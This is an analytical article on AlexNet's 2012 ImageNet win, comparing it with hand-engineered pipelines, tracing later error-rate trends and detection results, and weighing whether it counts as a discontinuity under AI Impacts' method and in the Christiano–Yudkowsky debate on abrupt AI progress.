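The network would have led by 14.5 points if it alone had used augmentation. Using augmentation with Fisher vectors too cut that lead by 2.7 points, less than a fifth, to 11.9. The AlexNet-like CNN-F scored 77.4% with augmentation, and its lead shrank from 12.0 points to 9.4 when Fisher vectors also used it.

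Colour also explains a little of the difference. When the researchers retrained CNN-M on grey images and used augmentation, it scored 77.0%, 2.9 points less than with colour but still 9 points above Fisher vectors. Adding colour measurements to the Fisher vectors raised their score by one point without augmentation but made no difference with it.

The network's descriptions were also much more compact. CNN-M scored 78.6% even when its description was reduced to 128 numbers, while the best Fisher vectors scored 68.0% with about 84,000. Adding Fisher vectors to CNN-F's description raised the score by only 0.6 points, and adding them to the best version of CNN-M raised it by almost nothing. The hand-designed Fisher vectors evidently contained very little useful information that CNN-M's description lacked.

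The network also computed descriptions faster, taking 2.4 seconds per photograph on one processor core with augmentation, compared with about 120 seconds for Fisher vectors. Training the network took much longer, from five days to three weeks on a graphics card.

In this comparison, the networks were trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs before any from VOC, while the Fisher-vector system had only the 5,011 VOC training photographs. The extra data must explain some of the remaining gap. But the pipelines in ILSVRC 2012 had the same labelled photographs as AlexNet's 16.4% entry, and the best of them still had an error rate almost 10 points higher.

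### An old method at a new size

The answer depends on whether AlexNet is compared with its rivals of 2012 or with the neural networks of 1998. Its advantage over the 2012 rivals was a method that learned its own features. Data and hardware alone can't explain why it beat their pipelines, since those teams had the same photographs and could have bought the same graphics cards. The method itself was decades old. In the prologue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues trace their network to the multilayer networks of the 1980s, which they say needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

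Those two shortages also best explain why the method succeeded on full-sized photographs in 2012 and not in 1998. The inventors' account could be biased, because the prologue argues that learning will always beat hand design when data and computation are plentiful. But they claim less credit for new ideas than they might have, and the measurements support their account. The refinements they tested separately each lowered top-5 error by about one percentage point or less, while training computation had grown by a factor of about 200,000.

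Dropout and the ReLU were the main recent additions to a largely old method. Without them, the Toronto team would have had to train a smaller network or train far more slowly. The evidence therefore suggests that the network did better because data and hardware had made the old method practical, and because the two new techniques helped to train it at that size.

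## What happened to error rates after 2012?

AlexNet held the contest's lowest error rate for a year. The 2013 winner had an error rate of 11.7% and the 2014 winner had 6.7%, both using only the supplied training images. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the dataset did not change after 2012, so all three winners were tested on the same photographs.

The organisers' record ends in 2014. The commonly quoted winning errors for the last three contests are 3.57% in 2015, 2.99% in 2016 and 2.25% in 2017, which are less certain than the organisers' figures. The 2015 figure is at least plausible. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) quotes an error of 4.49% on the validation images for a single ResNet, the design behind that year's winner. Averaging several networks usually lowers the error further.

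| Contest | Winning top-5 error | Fall in points | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.42% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.74% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 5.1 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% (less certain) | 3.1 | 46% |
| 2016 | 2.99% (less certain) | 0.6 | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% (less certain) | 0.7 | 25% |

The error rate fell by the most percentage points in 2012, but it fell by a larger proportion in 2014, and also in 2015 if the quoted figure is right.

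The winning error fell faster after AlexNet than before it, reaching 6.7% in 2014. If it had fallen from AlexNet's level at the old pace of 9% a year, it would have been 13.7%. That figure may understate the earlier pace, since XRCE cut the error of its own pipeline by 23% from 2010 to 2011, but even at 23% a year, the error in 2014 would have been 9.7%.

A steady cut of 36% a year from the 2011 error rate of 25.8% gives 16.4%, 10.5% and 6.7% for the next three contests. The actual rates were 16.4%, 11.7% and 6.7%. On the logarithmic scale, 2012 therefore looks like the first year of a faster trend. This may be partly luck, because a new method replaced an old one in 2012, while researchers were improving the new method in 2013 and 2014, and the gains did not have to be similar in size.

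Localization, which also requires a box around the object, fits this pattern less well. The winning error fell by 20% in 2012, AlexNet's year, then by 13% in 2013 and 15% in 2014. The task began in 2011, so there is no earlier rate of improvement to compare these with.

### How the other teams switched

In 2012, only one team in six used a deep convolutional network. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the "vast majority" of entries used one in 2013, and almost all teams did in 2014. Oxford's classification error fell from 27.0% in 2012 to 15.2% in 2013, and Amsterdam's fell from 29.6% to 14.3%. The National University of Singapore's pipeline had won VOC classification in 2012. The university's 2013 ILSVRC entry built on AlexNet and had an error of 13.0%.

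The contest also grew, to 24 teams in 2013 and 36 in 2014. Having more teams makes a lower best error rate more likely, even if the typical entry is no better, so some of the faster progress may be due to the larger number of entrants. However, the typical entry improved too. Of the 18 teams with a classification score in 2013, nine beat AlexNet's 16.4%.

Some of the first improvements were simple fixes to AlexNet. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) rebuilt the network and developed a way to show which patterns in a photograph each filter responded to. They found that the first layer had learned very coarse and very fine patterns but few in between, and that moving its filters four pixels at a time caused distortions in the second layer. They shrank the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and moved them two pixels at a time.

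On the validation images, these changes reduced the error of a single network from 18.1% to 16.5%. Zeiler and Fergus give 18.2% for a single AlexNet on the same images. Training the modified network took 12 days on one GTX 580, the graphics card model the Toronto team had used. An average of six networks had a test error of 14.8%, compared with 16.4% for AlexNet's entry, which Zeiler and Fergus list as an average of five networks. Matthew Zeiler's company, Clarifai, then won the 2013 contest by averaging several large networks, whose layout he had chosen with the same display technique.

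The leading networks of 2014 were deeper than AlexNet. Oxford's had up to 19 layers with adjustable weights, compared with AlexNet's eight, and came second with an error of 7.3%. GoogLeNet, the winner, added layers that condensed the data between stages, which let Google's team make the network deeper and wider without much more computation.

### Did the result carry over to detection?

Researchers argued vigorously about AlexNet's significance at the ILSVRC workshop in 2012. Girshick and colleagues describe the central issue as how far the result would carry over to object detection on PASCAL VOC. They tested this with R-CNN, which works as follows:

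1. Existing software proposes about 2,000 regions of the photograph that might contain some object.
2. The program stretches or squeezes each region to 227 × 227 pixels and runs it through a network with AlexNet's design, which describes it in 4,096 numbers.
3. A linear support vector machine for each category scores every region.
4. If two regions with high scores for the same category overlap too much, the program keeps only the one with the higher score.
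5. An optional last step adjusts the edges of the box.

VOC had too few labelled boxes to train a network of this size, so Girshick and colleagues first trained it on the ILSVRC 2012 classification photographs and then continued training it on regions from VOC, a step called fine-tuning.

| Test images | Method for comparison | Its mAP | R-CNN's mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | Deformable part model, version 5 | 33.7% | 58.5% |
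| VOC 2010 | SegDPM, then top of the leaderboard | 40.4% | 53.7% |
| ILSVRC 2013 detection | OverFeat, another convolutional network | 24.3% | 31.4% |

On the VOC 2010 images, hand-engineered detectors had been gaining little more than one point a year before R-CNN gained 13 points at once. Detection therefore has a clearer trend break than classification, although it came about a year later.

On VOC 2010, R-CNN scored 50.2% without the final box adjustment, while an Amsterdam pipeline that proposed regions with the same software but described them with visual words scored 35.1%. The improvement therefore did not come from better region proposals. Fine-tuning explains only part of the gain. On VOC 2007, R-CNN scored 46.2% without fine-tuning, 12.5 points above the part model. Fine-tuning raised this to 54.2%, and box adjustment to 58.5%.

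Later advances in image classification also improved object detection. When Girshick and colleagues replaced the AlexNet design with a 16-layer network from Oxford, R-CNN's detection score on VOC 2007 rose from 58.5% to 66.0%.

Using a convolutional network did not guarantee success. Most entrants in the 2013 ILSVRC detection task used one in some part of their system, but one of these entrants scored just 1.0%. The Amsterdam team won with 22.6%. It described regions with hand-designed colour measurements and used a network only to revise the scores, so hand-designed features were still central to a winning ILSVRC entry a year after AlexNet.

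The winning detection score almost doubled to 43.9% in 2014. The organisers had greatly enlarged the training set, and the winner also used the classification photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues estimate that each of these changes added about 1 to 4 points, and credit most of the 21-point rise to better methods.

### Where the first networks barely won, or lost

Researchers also tried networks trained on ImageNet as ready-made replacements for SIFT and Fisher vectors. In *DeCAF* (2013), Donahue, Jia and colleagues trained a support vector machine on the outputs of a late layer in an AlexNet-type network, without fine-tuning the network. Zeiler and Fergus did much the same with their own network, but retrained its last layer instead of using a support vector machine.

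| Benchmark | Best earlier result | Network trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (30 training images per category), accuracy | 84.3% | 86.5% and 86.9% |
| Caltech-256 (60 training images per category), accuracy | 55.2% | 74.2% |
| VOC 2012 classification, mAP | 82.2% | 79.0% |

On Caltech-101, the best earlier method combined five hand-engineered descriptions of each image. Donahue and colleagues beat it by 2.6 points and Zeiler and Fergus by 2.2. Those are small gains for networks that had the benefit of more than a million extra labelled photographs. The gain on Caltech-256 was much larger. With only six training images per category, the network beat the best earlier method trained on 60. (A few photographs appeared in both ImageNet and the Caltech collections, and Zeiler and Fergus removed them before training.)

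On VOC 2012, the network scored 3.2 points lower than the Singapore pipeline and did worse in 15 of the 20 categories. One reason may be that VOC photographs show whole scenes, often with several objects, while the network had to divide a total probability of 1 among the categories. In a photograph of a person on a bicycle, a high probability for "person" left little for "bicycle". Four of the five categories in which the network did better were animals: birds, cats, dogs and sheep.

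Despite this loss, networks could do well on VOC, as one did when it beat Fisher vectors by about 12 points in the Oxford comparison on VOC 2007. But in 2013, replacing only the features was not enough to beat the best complete pipeline on every benchmark.

The networks also depended heavily on ImageNet's labels. When Zeiler and Fergus trained the same kind of network on Caltech-101 alone, its accuracy was 46.5%, almost 38 points below the hand-engineered method. On Caltech-256 with 45 images per category, accuracy was 31.2% without ImageNet and 72.7% with it. Hand-engineered methods were still far better for anyone who had only a few thousand photographs and no pretrained network. The gains spread quickly partly because researchers could share pretrained networks, as Donahue and colleagues did when they released their network's weights and code.

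### The same methods on new photographs

For years, researchers chose designs by their scores on the same ImageNet validation photographs. This could have exaggerated both AlexNet's lead and the progress that followed.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this by building a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They collected candidate photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals, and paid crowd workers to check them under the original instructions. They then compared the top-1 accuracy of dozens of methods on the old and new photographs.

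| Method | Original photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet with 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| Best method on the original photographs | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Every method did worse on the new photographs, but AlexNet's lead over Fisher vectors fell only from 21.4 percentage points to 19.9. Its proportional advantage shrank more, from 33% fewer errors than Fisher vectors on the old photographs to 26% fewer on the new ones.

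The table overstates AlexNet's lead over its rivals. Recht and colleagues had to write their own Fisher-vector program, and its top-5 accuracy was 17% below the figure published in 2012. On the 2010 photographs, AlexNet had led a much better pipeline by about 8 points in top-1 accuracy. The new test shows that AlexNet keeps a large lead on unseen photographs, but it does not measure the lead over the best pipeline of the time.

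The gains made after AlexNet also appeared on the new photographs. The best later method was 26.4 percentage points more accurate than AlexNet on the original photographs and 28.2 points more accurate on the new ones. Across all the methods, each extra point of accuracy on the original photographs came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been adapting their methods to the original photographs, later methods should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues attribute the general drop in accuracy to the new photographs being slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

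### Comparisons with people

In 2014, a practised person could still label photographs slightly more accurately than GoogLeNet. On the same 1,500 photographs, GoogLeNet had an error rate of 6.8%, while the better of the organisers' two annotators had an error rate of 5.1%. Russakovsky and colleagues found the difference statistically significant (p = 0.022).

People without training do much worse. Five AI Impacts researchers and friends tried the task and had error rates of 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. By this rough standard, the best pipelines did about as well as the weakest of the five, and AlexNet did better than the typical one. AI Impacts concludes that programs took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only three more, from 2012 to 2015, to pass a trained one.

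The 2015 date for machines surpassing human accuracy is less certain. AI Impacts bases it on ResNet's 4.49% error rate, but the human figure comes from one person, and the choice of photographs alone gives it a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way. The winning entry's commonly quoted 3.57% is more clearly below the human figure, but it would not beat two people working together. On 204 photographs that two annotators labelled, both were wrong on only 2.4%, while GoogLeNet missed 4.9%.

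People and programs also made different mistakes. About 37% of the better annotator's errors involved telling apart similar kinds of animal, such as breeds of dog, and another 24% arose because the annotator did not realise that the right category was on the list. Fine distinctions accounted for only 7% of GoogLeNet's errors, while small or thin objects accounted for 21% and photographs altered by colour filters for 13%. A lower total error therefore did not make a program better than people at recognising objects in general. Recht and colleagues add that claims of human-level performance need caution because accuracy depends heavily on how the organisers selected the photographs.

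### How much room was left?

Labelling problems matter more as error falls. GoogLeNet made roughly 100 mistakes on the 1,500 photographs, 24 of them on pictures containing many objects, with little indication of which one the label named. Those 24 and the five wrongly labelled photographs make up 1.9% of the sample. The commonly quoted winning error in 2017 was 2.25%. A program can get below 1.9% by learning which objects the labels tend to name, but that does not make it much better at recognising what is in a picture.

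The smaller gains of 2016 and 2017 may therefore reflect how little top-5 error was left to remove, rather than slower progress in methods. AI Impacts found that ImageNet scores were still rising in 2020, though more slowly than before. Top-1 accuracy leaves more room for improvement, since the best network from 2018 in the study by Recht and colleagues scored 96% on top-5 but only 83% on top-1.

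### What drove the faster pace

Faster progress after 2012 could have come from better methods, more computation or more data. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the share of each from published results for ImageNet networks. Without its error term, their model of top-1 accuracy P is

$$P=\sigma(C)\,\sigma(D),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$$C=0.889+0.159\,(\text{year}-2012)+0.154\,\ln(\text{computation})$$

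$$D=1.783+0.019\,(\text{year}-2012)+0.063\,\ln(\text{training images})$$

Computation and training images are expressed as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The terms with the year represent better algorithms, which make each operation or image more effective. The formula gives 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%, for AlexNet. It gives 69% with the algorithms of 2015 and the same computation and data, 66% with the algorithms of 2012 and ten times the computation, and 73% with both changes.

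The credit for each change depends on the order. Better algorithms add 8.1 points if they come first and 6.7 if the extra computation comes first. Erdil and Besiroglu average over all possible orders, a method known as Shapley values. In this example, that credits algorithms with 7.4 of the 12.5 points, or 59%. Their results for real networks are:

| From AlexNet to | Algorithms | Computation | Data |
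|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
| ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | – |
| BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |

In the first years after AlexNet, when researchers trained networks on the same ILSVRC photographs, better algorithms contributed about twice as much as extra computation to lowering error rates. One change was that networks became deeper. ResNet had as many as 152 layers in 2015, and *A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (Altenberger and Lenz, 2018) describes the best networks of its time as having hundreds. The contribution from computation caught up later, as researchers trained much larger networks on more images.

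Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. An earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown estimated a halving time of 16 months, based on the computation that later networks needed to match AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the result of this method can vary about tenfold depending on the target accuracy.

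The percentages also separate algorithms from computation too cleanly, because some designs work well only at large scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who updated a small convolutional network from 1989 with modern techniques. He more than halved its error without extra data or computation. But a miniature version of the vision transformer, the design behind ViT-H/14, performed poorly when he ran it with the computation of the 1989 network.

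## How did analysts who tested for a discontinuity judge the 2012 result?

AI Impacts measured AlexNet's jump using the procedure it had developed for ships, bridges and superconductors. It found AlexNet three to six years ahead of the earlier trend, which is less than the ten years it requires before reporting a discontinuity. Others called 2012 a discontinuity or a turning point based on much the same error rates. Much of the disagreement arises because the analysts compared AlexNet with different things.

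### From error rates to years

AI Impacts counts the years of progress that a new record represents at the earlier rate, less the years that actually passed. Let y<sub>1</sub> be the value at the start of the trend, y<sub>n−1</sub> the last record before the new one, and y<sub>n</sub> the new record, with dates t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>n−1</sub> and t<sub>n</sub>. The earlier rate r and the discontinuity D, in years, are

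$$r=\frac{y_{n-1}-y_1}{t_{n-1}-t_1},\qquad D=\frac{y_n-y_{n-1}}{r}-(t_n-t_{n-1})$$

The rate depends only on the two ends of the trend, because the group does not fit a line through the points in between. A researcher decides where the trend begins, so if a quantity barely moved from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, the rate for a 1992 record may cover only the years since 1967. Because of the subtraction at the end, progress that only catches up with the trend does not count toward D. If a century passes without progress and then all the progress expected in that time arrives at once, D is zero.

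For ImageNet, the winning errors of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012 reproduce the group's answers.

| | Raw error (points) | Logarithm (halvings) | Reciprocal (images per mistake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from 2010 to 2011 | 2.4 | 0.128 | 0.330 |
| Gain from 2011 to 2012 | 9.4 | 0.654 | 2.222 |
| Years of progress at the earlier rate | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| Discontinuity after subtracting one year | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
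| AI Impacts' rounded figure | 3 | 4 | 6 |

If the winning error rate had kept improving at its earlier pace, it would have reached AlexNet's level in about 2015 on the raw scale, 2016 on the logarithmic scale and 2018 on the reciprocal scale.

### The ten-year threshold

AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it represents at least ten years of progress and large if it represents at least a hundred. AlexNet fell short of ten years on all three scales, so AI Impacts (2020) concluded in its February case study that it had not produced a discontinuity of more than ten years. The group kept a separate list of notable jumps below the threshold and linked the six-year figure to that list.

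To be ten years ahead of schedule after one year, AlexNet would have needed to make eleven years of progress. That would have meant an error rate of 13.3% on the reciprocal scale or 9.7% on the logarithmic scale, and no winner got as low as 9.7% until 2014. On the raw scale, no result could have been ten years ahead. At 2.4 points a year, eliminating all 25.8 points of error would have been 10.75 years of progress, or 9.75 years ahead of schedule.

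AI Impacts applies the same ten-year threshold to pyramids and computer programs. Ten years is a short time in the history of bridges, but ILSVRC held only eight contests. A common threshold lets the project compare very different technologies and suits its main purpose, finding out how often progress leaps far ahead of a trend. It is a poor measure of how much an advance mattered in its own field. Katja Grace (2020), one of the project's main authors, observes that famous innovations often turned out not to be discontinuous. Penicillin, for example, did not produce a ten-year jump in progress on reducing American syphilis deaths, partly because the drug it replaced already worked.

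A more serious difficulty is that the record is short. AI Impacts sometimes excludes a result if it has fewer than two earlier ones to compare it with, and AlexNet had exactly two. Because the shape of the earlier curve is "entirely ambiguous", the group assumes a straight line for simplicity. Any two points lie on a straight line on any scale, so the 2010 and 2011 results cannot show which scale is right, or even whether an improvement of 2.4 points was typical for a year.

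A longer record, like the one for computer chess, makes it easier to judge whether a jump is unusual. AI Impacts tracked the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and progress was so smooth that, as Grace remarks, a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet was also about four years ahead on the logarithmic scale. But two earlier contests are too few to show how much the winning error normally varied around its trend, so we can't tell from them alone whether a four-year jump was unusual.

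To handle this problem, AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher separately judges it to be a clear departure from an established trend, which is harder to show when the record is short or irregular. AlexNet missed the threshold for a discontinuity, so robustness did not affect the verdict. Even if its error had been 9%, two earlier data points would have been a weak basis for calling the jump robust.

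### The other trends in the project

AI Impacts investigated 38 trends and found at least one substantial discontinuity in 20 of them, including 15 with a large one. The trend in ImageNet error was among the 18 without a substantial discontinuity. The largest jumps in other trends were much bigger than any in ImageNet error. For example, according to Grace, the power of explosives per unit of weight roughly quadrupled over about a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons multiplied it by more than two thousand. AI Impacts measures that jump as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

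The group collected suggestions of abrupt progress from friends, from readers and through a bounty, and chose trends that seemed likely to contain some. The 20 trends therefore do not show that about half of all technologies progress in jumps, and the group treats its totals as a loose upper bound. The totals could also be too low, because researchers covered only a short period of some trends. For ImageNet they had three contests and could test only the third, whereas they followed the size of Royal Navy ships from 1637 to 1876, which gave many chances to find a jump.

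Since AlexNet was a single new record, the frequency of discontinuities per record is a closer comparison than the frequency per trend. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large, robust discontinuities, so it is ordinary for a new record not to be one. AI Impacts examined the ImageNet record precisely because AlexNet stood out in it, so the figure doesn't give the odds that AlexNet would be such a discontinuity.

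The amount of data may also have affected the verdicts. Grace reports that for seven of the trends, the researchers usually had too little data for a long-term trend and mostly checked whether one particular development could have been a jump. They found no discontinuities in those seven, but found at least one in each of the ten trends that seemed linear at some times and exponential at others. ImageNet error, with its two earlier data points, is much like the seven, so a verdict of "no discontinuity" may reflect a lack of evidence more than steady progress.

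Only two of the trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither had a substantial discontinuity. Grace notes that two cases are few.

### Judging the curve by eye

Sarah Constantin reached a different conclusion in the first of her two 2017 blog posts, which compared progress in games, image recognition, speech recognition and language, mostly by looking at graphs. She called deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, clearly a discontinuous advance over other algorithms in image recognition. She saw a similar discontinuity in speech recognition, where deep learning arrived in 2011, but none in chess or in tests of language.

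In the same post she described ImageNet accuracy as rising dramatically from 2012 and then levelling off. Readers objected that gains have to shrink as accuracy nears 100%. She added a correction saying that ImageNet results had improved roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, with a discontinuity in 2012, when measured by the negative logarithm of the error. In the second post she plotted the series on that scale and said only that it "looks linear".

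These descriptions can be reconciled. AlexNet's gain was about five times the previous year's, so it looks like a jump if the series stops at 2012. But if the commonly quoted error for 2016 is right, the gain was only about a fifth larger than the average yearly gain from 2010 to 2016. The whole series looks like a fairly straight line with a flat first year. Constantin did not say how large a departure from the line she would call a discontinuity, so her verdict is harder to check than AI Impacts'.

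Constantin also raised the possibility that the breaks in image and speech recognition were no larger than the additional processing power would predict, which AI Impacts' calculation does not account for. AlexNet did use far more computation than a typical network of its time, but Constantin did not test whether this explained its lead. A jump in performance over time can disappear when progress is measured against computation, if someone used more computation that year.

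When the contest organisers called 2012 a "turning point", they were judging methods. They had seen every entry, so they were well placed to know when teams changed methods, although they had some interest in showing that their contest had mattered. If AlexNet had won by one percentage point and the other teams had still switched to convolutional networks, 2012 would still have been a turning point in methods, but AI Impacts would have counted no jump because error had not fallen unusually fast.

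### When a jump begins a faster trend

AI Impacts' AlexNet calculation uses no results from after 2012, so it cannot show whether there was a lasting change in the pace of progress. Judging by eye, Grace found that 15 of the project's 38 trends in other technologies had a fairly sharp change in growth rate at some time. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She concludes that a discontinuity makes further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that others should check before relying on it.

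One of Grace's examples is the height of the tallest structures. By her figures, the record took seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century the record was 146.5 metres. Grace regards the change in growth rate as the more basic event and the first jump as its start. She says something similar about superconductors. Their record temperature was around 30 kelvin in 1986, over 90 in 1987 and around 125 by 1988, as researchers discovered one related material after another.

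AlexNet is not among her examples because its jump was below the threshold. But the winning error rate fell faster in the years after AlexNet than before it, a smaller version of the pattern she describes.

A test for single jumps can miss rapid progress spread over several years. Grace explains that it did so for land speed records, when they were treated as one trend, because the new records came so close together that none was very far from the average pace since the first one. Each fast year also raises the average against which the next is measured. The 2014 ImageNet winner cut the error rate by a larger proportion than AlexNet did, but it was less than one year ahead of the logarithmic trend from 2010 because AlexNet and the 2013 winner had already made that trend steeper. A series of such years could transform a field without any of them coming close to the ten-year threshold.

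A record can also jump when a technology improves for years before it can compete, as happened with transatlantic travel. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first plane to do so, in 1919, was around four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' first plane, if it had had the range, would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Neural networks may similarly have improved on small images before it became practical to train them on full-sized photographs.

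### Do researchers smooth their own curves?

A benchmark curve can be smooth even when some advances are large. Ryan Greenblatt's forum post *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* observes that the best ImageNet results had improved smoothly, especially over the previous seven years, although a short list of ideas seemed to explain most of the improvement. Some of the smoothness came from steady growth in computation. Greenblatt suggests that the rest came partly from researchers' incentives. Researchers get recognition for beating the best published result, so once their new method has done that, they have less reason to keep tuning it.

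His main example is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers during training. Greenblatt considers it a large advance because removing it would make the networks of his time much worse, even after retuning. Yet the paper that introduced it reported a top-5 error of 4.82%, only 2.4% lower in relative terms than the previous best of 4.94%. He thinks the researchers probably stopped improving their network once they had passed the record.

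This is plausible, but the two error rates cannot show why the researchers stopped. With the error below 5%, ambiguous photographs and wrong labels also left less room for improvement. Greenblatt describes his post as quickly written and not thorough. He also names an exception, ResNet, which beat the previous record by a wide margin, and suggests the effect is weaker when a large improvement is easy to get.

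Greenblatt does not discuss AlexNet, and the incentives in 2012 were somewhat different. ILSVRC entrants could not know what score they would need to win, so they had more reason to keep improving than someone who only needed to beat a published figure. They did know that the 2011 winner had an error rate of 25.8%, and the Toronto team beat that by more than nine percentage points. If incentives usually smooth a benchmark curve, they did not do so that year, which puts AlexNet closer to ResNet than to batch normalisation.

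One reader of the post agreed that incentives add more points along the curve, but did not think they prevent discontinuities. Another argued that the first few innovations in a technology tend to be more abrupt than later ones. Early planes went quickly from barely flying to covering several kilometres, while airliners now improve only modestly each year. On this view, we should expect a young technology to make a large jump, as in 2012, and then progress more smoothly. It is hard to say how young the technology was, because deep networks were new to full-sized photographs in 2012, but LeCun and colleagues were already using convolutional networks to read digits in 1998.

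### AlexNet in the argument over abrupt progress

The same question comes up in a long-running argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Christiano expects AI's effects on the world to grow quickly but gradually before AI becomes extremely powerful, while Yudkowsky thinks they could arrive abruptly. In a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, another participant, Carl Shulman, mentions AlexNet.

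Shulman argues that with thousands or millions of people contributing to technology, including computer science, individual ideas have rarely produced enormous leaps. But he allows that a milestone is more likely to fall during an "unusually friendly part/jump of a tech tree", and gives AlexNet and the move of neural networks to graphics processors as his example. He therefore treats AlexNet as a jump, though he generally expects smooth progress. He attributes the jump to hardware as much as to the network itself, and distinguishes the move to graphics processors from an algorithmic change with no precedent in computer science.

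In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger asks why the history of ships and bridges should bear on whether some powerful new algorithm exists. Ajeya Cotra replies that AI Impacts is asking how often someone finds an innovation far better than the current baseline when people are already putting a lot of resources into improving a technology. By her account, Christiano doesn't consider the first aeroplane flight a discontinuity, because hardly anyone had been trying to increase the height people could fly. He expects smooth change in quantities that many people are working hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile.

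By that standard, a jump in ImageNet error in 2012 is weak evidence against gradual progress, because few of the many people working on image recognition were competing on this score. Grace leaves open whether jumps are less common in trends that receive more direct effort, so the argument is reasonable but untested.

Yudkowsky agrees that benchmark trends are likely to continue, but because he expects people to optimise for the benchmark itself. This can keep the score on trend without a matching improvement in what the benchmark is supposed to measure, which makes the trend less informative. He thinks a break in how intelligent a program seems overall would be more informative, but also much harder to measure and bet on. AlexNet's lead over Fisher vectors was nearly as large on the new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected in 2019, which is some evidence that its lead on ImageNet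 did not come mainly from optimising for the benchmark.

Commenting on an essay by Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that people looking back on any development can always find some part of it that was continuous (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction had a predecessor that almost did, an hour earlier. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at the board game Go, added little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength. Yudkowsky's examples do not include AlexNet, but the distinction between continuity in techniques and continuity in performance fits it well. Convolutional layers, max-pooling and training on graphics processors all had clear predecessors, so the ingredients developed gradually, but this does not establish whether the ImageNet score did.

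### Where the disagreement is about facts

None of these people disputes the error rates. AI Impacts and Constantin can both be right about 2012, because a lead of about four years on the logarithmic scale is below AI Impacts' threshold but may well be what Constantin meant by a discontinuity. AI Impacts itself uses the phrase "discontinuous jumps" for its results of three, four and six years. The organisers' statement about methods is compatible with both views. If AI Impacts had set its threshold at three years, it would have reached the opposite verdict on the logarithmic and reciprocal scales.

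Constantin also compared the 2012 result with other entries from that year, while AI Impacts compared it with earlier progress. Constantin's first verdict, that deep learning outperformed other algorithms, was based on the gap between AlexNet's 16.4% error and the 26.2% of the best competing pipeline. That gap would be just as large if the winning error had been falling by five points a year before 2012. AI Impacts' result would not hold in that case, because the new record would represent less than two years of progress on the raw scale, and the discontinuity would be less than one year.

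The size of the jump in years therefore depends on how fast progress was before AlexNet, and AI Impacts had only one yearly gain from which to estimate that. There are two other factual questions. The first is whether computation could account for AlexNet's lead. Constantin was unsure, whereas Shulman treats the move to graphics processors as part of what made the jump. The second is whether the faster progress after 2012 was new, since Grace's pattern applies to AlexNet only if it was. If neural networks had already been improving that quickly on images, the change may have appeared late in the ImageNet contest.

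## How far does the verdict depend on the baseline and the scale?

AI Impacts divided AlexNet's gain by the previous year's gain and concluded that AlexNet was three to six years ahead of the earlier trend. The previous year's gain was only 2.4 percentage points on the raw scale, so a modest change in it changes the answer a lot. The table shows the same calculation with other inputs. Only the first row matches a published verdict, and the other rows are new calculations from published error rates.

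| Baseline | Earlier errors | AlexNet's error | Years, raw scale | Years, logarithmic scale | Years, reciprocal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winners | 28.2%, 25.8% | 16.4% | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Contest winners, with AlexNet's extra-data entry | 28.2%, 25.8% | 15.3% | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Best methods on the 2010 test photographs | 28.2%, 25.7% | 17.0% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Contest winners if NEC had not entered in 2010 | 33.6%, 25.8% | 16.4% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
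| Time pipelines needed to catch up after 2012 | 28.2%, 26.2% (two years apart) | 16.4% | 9.8 | 12.7 | 16.9 |

The extra-data entry makes the jump look larger, but the comparison is unfair because the winners of 2010 and 2011 had no extra photographs. The third row is fairer than the first two because all three methods labelled the same photographs. It uses the Fisher-vector pipeline as the record for 2011, which lowers the jump by less than a year on every scale.

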